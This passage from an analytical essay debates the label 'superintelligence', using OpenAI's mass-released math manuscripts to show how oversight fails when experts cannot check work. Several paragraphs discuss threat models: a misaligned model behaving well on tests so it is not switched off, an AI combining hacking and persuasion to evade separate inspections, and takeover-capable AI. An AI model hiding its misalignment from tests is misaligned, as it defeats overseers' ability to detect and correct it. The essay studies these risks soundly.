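3. People who use one name for both kinds of system will tend to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.
4. Calling present models superintelligent therefore makes it look as if researchers know more about controlling superintelligence than they do.

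A model's performance on tasks people can check can reveal little about its performance on the rest. Suppose a model behaves well on 1,000 tasks chosen at random from those people can check. If its true failure rate on such tasks were 0.3%, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the real rate is probably lower. But if nobody can judge 20% of the model's work, its overall failure rate could still be anywhere from almost zero to just over 20%.

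The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people will apply evidence about one system to another because the two share a name. A careful researcher could call GPT-6 Astra superintelligent and still remember which of its outputs anyone had checked. The label could also make people too worried rather than too relaxed. If an agent running on a present model cheats on a test, someone who calls that model a superintelligence may conclude that superintelligences cheat.

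Another reply to the argument is that people already struggle to check some of what present models produce, so they can learn how oversight fails without waiting for a superintelligence. The best recent example comes from mathematics.

### Checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased internal model had largely written. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts address 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

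OpenAI also supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. By late November, Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each manuscript has one main result, Lean proofs cover roughly 300 results and leave about 420 for people to check.

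OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae cites a Scientific American report that credits experts. Either way, someone found the error within a day, so at least that part of the work could be checked.

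The rest will take much longer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed notable to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

Some of the difficulty in following a model's work comes from bad writing, not from the model being cleverer than mathematicians. A bad writer of ordinary ability can be just as hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and told her it was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

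The number of manuscripts is another obstacle. If a specialist needed 40 hours for each of the 420 without a Lean proof, reviewing them all would take 16,800 hours, or about nine years of one person's full-time work. The real total is probably higher, since Lee notes that some long technical papers take years to review. In August, OpenAI had released a selection of ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, few enough for experts to divide among themselves. The company knew that review would be a problem, since it had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is "hard to establish without expert review".

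Lean removes much of this work, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose a model tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but its Lean code mistakenly counts every odd number as prime. Lean would accept a valid one-line proof, because every such number is the sum of two odd numbers, but the proof wouldn't solve the original problem.

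A milder mismatch has already happened. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two separate proofs.

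On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five physicists on a committee are holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. For now, everyone else has to rely on the company and the committee.

Judging the successes also requires knowing how many problems the model attempted. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 families of results cover about 9% of them if each family answers one problem. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. Knowing how often the model offered a convincing proof that turned out to be wrong would be even more useful for oversight.

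So the reply is partly right. The manuscripts let people study now what happens when a model produces work faster than experts can judge it. They give much less support to the idea that a superintelligence would behave well. The results people can trust most are the ones a computer has checked, so they belong with the checkable tasks. Mathematics is also unusually easy to oversee, because software such as Lean can check formal proofs. No comparable tool can determine whether a new drug is worth its side effects or whether a company's next model is safe to release.

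### One threshold or many?

The mathematicians had trouble with oversight even though nobody has built a superintelligence. The complaint about treating superintelligence as a single future event is based on this.

- People lose oversight of a field when they can no longer tell good work from bad in it.
- Models' abilities are uneven and some work is easier to check, so this will happen at different times in different fields.
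- People who wait for superintelligence before they prepare will be too late in the fields where it happens early.
- *Conclusion:* planning for one threshold leaves people unprepared for the early failures.

A rough model shows how large the difference can be. If people have a 20% chance of losing oversight by 2030 in each of ten independent fields, the chance that they lose it in at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the chance that they lose it in all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Starting work now will therefore seem urgent to someone thinking about losing oversight in any one field, but not to someone thinking only about losing it in all ten.

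The fields are probably not independent, though. If a single general improvement would defeat oversight in every field at once, both chances would be 20%. So the disagreement is largely about how closely progress in one field is tied to progress in the others.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the best-known case for one decisive threshold. They argue that people have to develop alignment methods on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that these methods must then work on the first AI strong enough to do it. People can learn from a failure on the weaker AI and try again, but a failure on the stronger one may leave nobody alive to do so.

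A general system could also combine its abilities in ways that a list of fields would not show. It might hack to get money and computers, and persuade people to do physical work for it. Inspectors who assessed hacking and persuasion separately might find each manageable.

Tests on weaker systems are less informative if a misaligned system has a reason to behave well while people can still switch it off. Suppose researchers initially think a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model would pass their tests 99% of the time, and a misaligned but cautious one 98% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is aligned is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98), or about 50.3%, barely higher than the initial 50%. If the misaligned model were careless and passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to about 91%.

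The strength of this objection to learning from present models depends on how suddenly abilities grow. If abilities grow gradually, researchers can study a model only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one, and it may fail to hide its misalignment. Researchers would still have to know which model was the last safe one to study.

The two positions are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares's threshold, like the one in the draft treaty, concerns whether an AI could overpower humanity, which is a different question from whether a toxicologist can still check a model's toxicology. Asking whether a model is "superintelligent yet" doesn't answer either question. OpenAI's weak supervisors did far better on language tasks than at predicting raters' preferences, so successful supervision in one field is poor evidence about another.

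### A word for the extreme case

Another complaint is that people who discuss catastrophic risk need a name for AI that far surpasses every human at nearly everything, and "superintelligence" was that name. If the word also covers chatbots, they have to explain which meaning they intend each time or risk being misunderstood.

Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence". A reader can't tell whether the report concerns today's ChatGPT, more autonomous agents, or a hypothetical system smarter than any human, and each would need different rules.

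"AGI" may already have lost its usefulness in the same way. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares the term to a cloud that looks like one object from a distance but is spread over a wide area. When all AI was narrow, people could use the term and understand each other. Present systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions of AGI and falling well short of others. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier AI hadn't been.

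Toner still finds "superintelligence" usable as a rough name for AI far smarter than people in most or all ways, because no current system is close to that. A reader disagreed in a comment, saying that misleading definitions of the term had already appeared. The reader has a point, because by Toner's own reasoning a term stops being useful once present systems meet some of its definitions, and a spam filter now meets the definition in the US order.

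Some people who write about AI risk would give up the word "superintelligence" and call the extreme case "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could not hope to outwit it. They expect that most AI people will want to talk about in the next few years will be somewhat general and somewhat superhuman, so anyone who insists on the strict meaning of "superintelligence" will spend a lot of time correcting others. They think a clumsy technical name is more likely to keep its meaning because nobody wants to use it for anything else.

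Others would defend the old meaning of "superintelligence". They argue that Bostrom's definition is well established, and that until recently hardly anyone called a machine superintelligent for beating most people at a few tasks. If they abandon a term whenever marketers adopt it, they will have to abandon its replacement too. They agree that finer distinctions are useful, but think people should draw them to think clearly, not to avoid words that marketers have taken up.

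Another candidate is "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, used for systems powerful enough to change society radically. Toner recommends that speakers name the specific milestone they expect to change things, such as AI that can do all AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy and chips.

| Term | What it refers to | What makes it hard to apply |
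|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming superintelligence | AI far beyond the combined abilities of humanity | no unit measures those abilities |
| Takeover-capable AI | AI that could seize control if it tried | the answer depends on people's defences as well as the AI |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that could keep itself running without people | the answer depends on which machines and materials it can reach |
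| Fully automated AI research | AI that can do all the work of improving AI | mostly the companies themselves have the evidence |
| Transformative AI | AI that radically changes society | a system can do this without being hard to control |

"Takeover-capable" seems the most useful of these terms for discussions of control. It names the danger directly, and it doesn't assume that an AI must be far more intelligent than people to take over. People have seized control of countries without being much cleverer than their rivals. Companies are also unlikely to use the term in marketing. But a model could stop qualifying because people had improved their security, so the term can't replace a measure of what the model itself can do.

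The term also leaves out AI that couldn't take control itself but could build another AI that could. The distinction matters for safety because people may be able to contain the first kind of AI by denying it computing power, but may have no way to contain one that can already overpower them.

Toner also suggests that people who expect AI to transform the world describe vivid outcomes, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such descriptions are hard to misunderstand, but they are less useful for deciding when to act, because by the time anyone observes such growth, it may be too late to prevent what caused it.

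The labels' lack of an agreed meaning is a minor problem, because researchers can define a term at the start of a paper. The Future of Life Institute's petition defined its term in one sentence. The labels mainly mislead people who read only the headline.

### Present harms and the firms behind them

The critics so far accept that the extreme case deserves a name, but others think that talk of superintelligence is itself a distraction. O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that claims about superintelligence are speculative, while many other harms of AI are certain. Policymakers have limited time, money and political capital, so time spent on superintelligence is likely to leave less for addressing those harms.

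O'Shaughnessy's best example is the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI developers in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any that existed then, so companies could sign them without changing the products they were selling. Altman likewise told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was not aimed at what models could do at the time and, according to O'Shaughnessy, brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

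O'Shaughnessy also worries that if leaders treat AI as a matter of national security, they will discuss it in places such as the National Security Council, where groups that know about civil rights or working conditions have little access. And if leaders believe superintelligence is close, they may accept expensive measures they would otherwise reject, such as training licences that small companies can't afford.

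Part of his case looks weaker now. He doubted that more data and computing power would keep bringing large improvements, and described AI as unable to cope with unfamiliar events. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with that. But limited attention is a problem however quickly AI improves, and his argument about who takes part in the discussion doesn't depend on a technical forecast.

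In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested whether the public gets distracted. They showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others described its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. This counts against the idea that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another. It doesn't settle O'Shaughnessy's point, because it is harder for a committee to draft two bills at once than for a member of the public to worry about two risks.

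Attention to extreme risks can also lead to rules for present products. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, apply to models that customers already use. Whether talk of superintelligence protects companies from regulation depends on what the resulting rules cover.

An opinion piece in ITWeb focuses more on the firms. When an AI agent does something its developers didn't want, people say that it has "gone rogue", which blames the machine for a failure of design or supervision. But someone gave the agent its permissions and passwords. The article recommends independent testing, incident reports and penalties for preventable failures, none of which requires deciding whether the agent was superintelligent. It also suggests that companies profit from alarm by presenting the dangers of AI as another reason to give them money.

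Someone who expects superintelligence can agree with nearly all of this. A zoo is responsible for an escaped tiger precisely because a tiger can act by itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers superintelligence a grave danger, and its draft treaty still places its restrictions on the people who train models.

ITWeb also compares predictions about AI with the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 because they stored years as two digits. It describes the year 2000 problem as a repairable engineering fault that people treated as an apocalypse. The comparison can equally support taking warnings about AI seriously, because people did the extensive repairs in response to warnings they believed. The cases also differ in that programmers knew what would cause the failures and exactly when, which alignment researchers don't know about AI.

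### Is intelligence one quantity?

The same ITWeb article objects that "superintelligence" merges speed, recall, reasoning and judgement into one property that can simply be increased. In a related argument, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and point out that people have always gained power by using tools (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and that it is not more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. That would give governments time to deal with problems as they appear.

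The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity is weak against Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain is ahead however one weighs the domains. Similarly, a decathlete who beats another in all ten events is better under any scoring table. Present models beat people in some domains and not in others, so ranking them against people does depend on the weighting. The objection therefore counts most against calling present models superintelligent. It also counts against Bostrom's formula for the speed of an intelligence explosion, which treats intelligence as a single quantity with a rate of change.

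Chess shows the limits of comparing AI with people who use AI. A person with a modern engine plays at best about as well as the engine alone, because the person has nothing useful to add. The comparison also assumes that the AI is on the person's side. If the AI gives bad advice that the person can't recognize, the pair may do worse than the person would alone.

People who expect superintelligence can also answer the argument about slow adoption, because the adoption that matters most to them happens inside AI companies, which can use a new model for research on the day they finish it. The share of its research that Anthropic credits to Claude rose sharply in 2026, without any hospital or bank having to change its procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that faster research doesn't remove the obstacles outside the company, where new products still have to be tested and trusted.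 The disagreement is about how much an AI could do without cooperation from institutions that are slow to change, and a better definition of intelligence wouldn't resolve it.

### Do names change people's judgement?

Most of these complaints assume that a name affects how people think. The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that this had happened in his own field in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He noticed that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the program understood something. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested renaming the part "G0034" to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood.

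McDermott's example of the damage was the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program whose name had caused a lot of excitement. He thought a dull description of its search method would have been a better name. Newer names can be tested by swapping in a similar description. If SpaceX called its "Super Intelligence" segment "chatbot and computer rental", investors would see the same accounts and have a clearer idea of the business.

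McDermott relied on examples, but Markus Langer and colleagues tested the effect of terminology in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), in two studies with 397 and 622 participants. They varied the name for systems that make decisions about people, using terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The term affected how laypeople perceived and evaluated the systems, including how complex they thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. Langer and colleagues warn that companies could therefore choose a term strategically, and that studies using different terms may get different results.

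These experiments make it plausible that "super intelligence" would change what the public expects of a chatbot, as Tom's Guide fears. The term is much stronger than "algorithm", so its effect could be larger, or people could dismiss it as advertising. The participants were laypeople, and neither their answers nor McDermott's anecdotes measure how the word affects the judgement of alignment researchers or policymakers. The complaint about evidence mainly concerns those two groups. Experts may resist a label because they know the systems well, but McDermott thought the experts he criticised had fooled themselves.

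An experiment could test whether the labels mislead. Researchers would read the same report on a model's good behaviour, except that half the copies would call it a "frontier model" and the other half a "superintelligence". They would then estimate the chance that the same training method would work on a system whose outputs nobody could check. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a standard rule of thumb says that detecting a 10-point difference would require 16 × (25 / 10)², or 100 people in each group. Recruiting 200 alignment researchers would be hard but possible. Recruiting policymakers would be harder, since they are busier and many have already taken a public position on the word "superintelligence".
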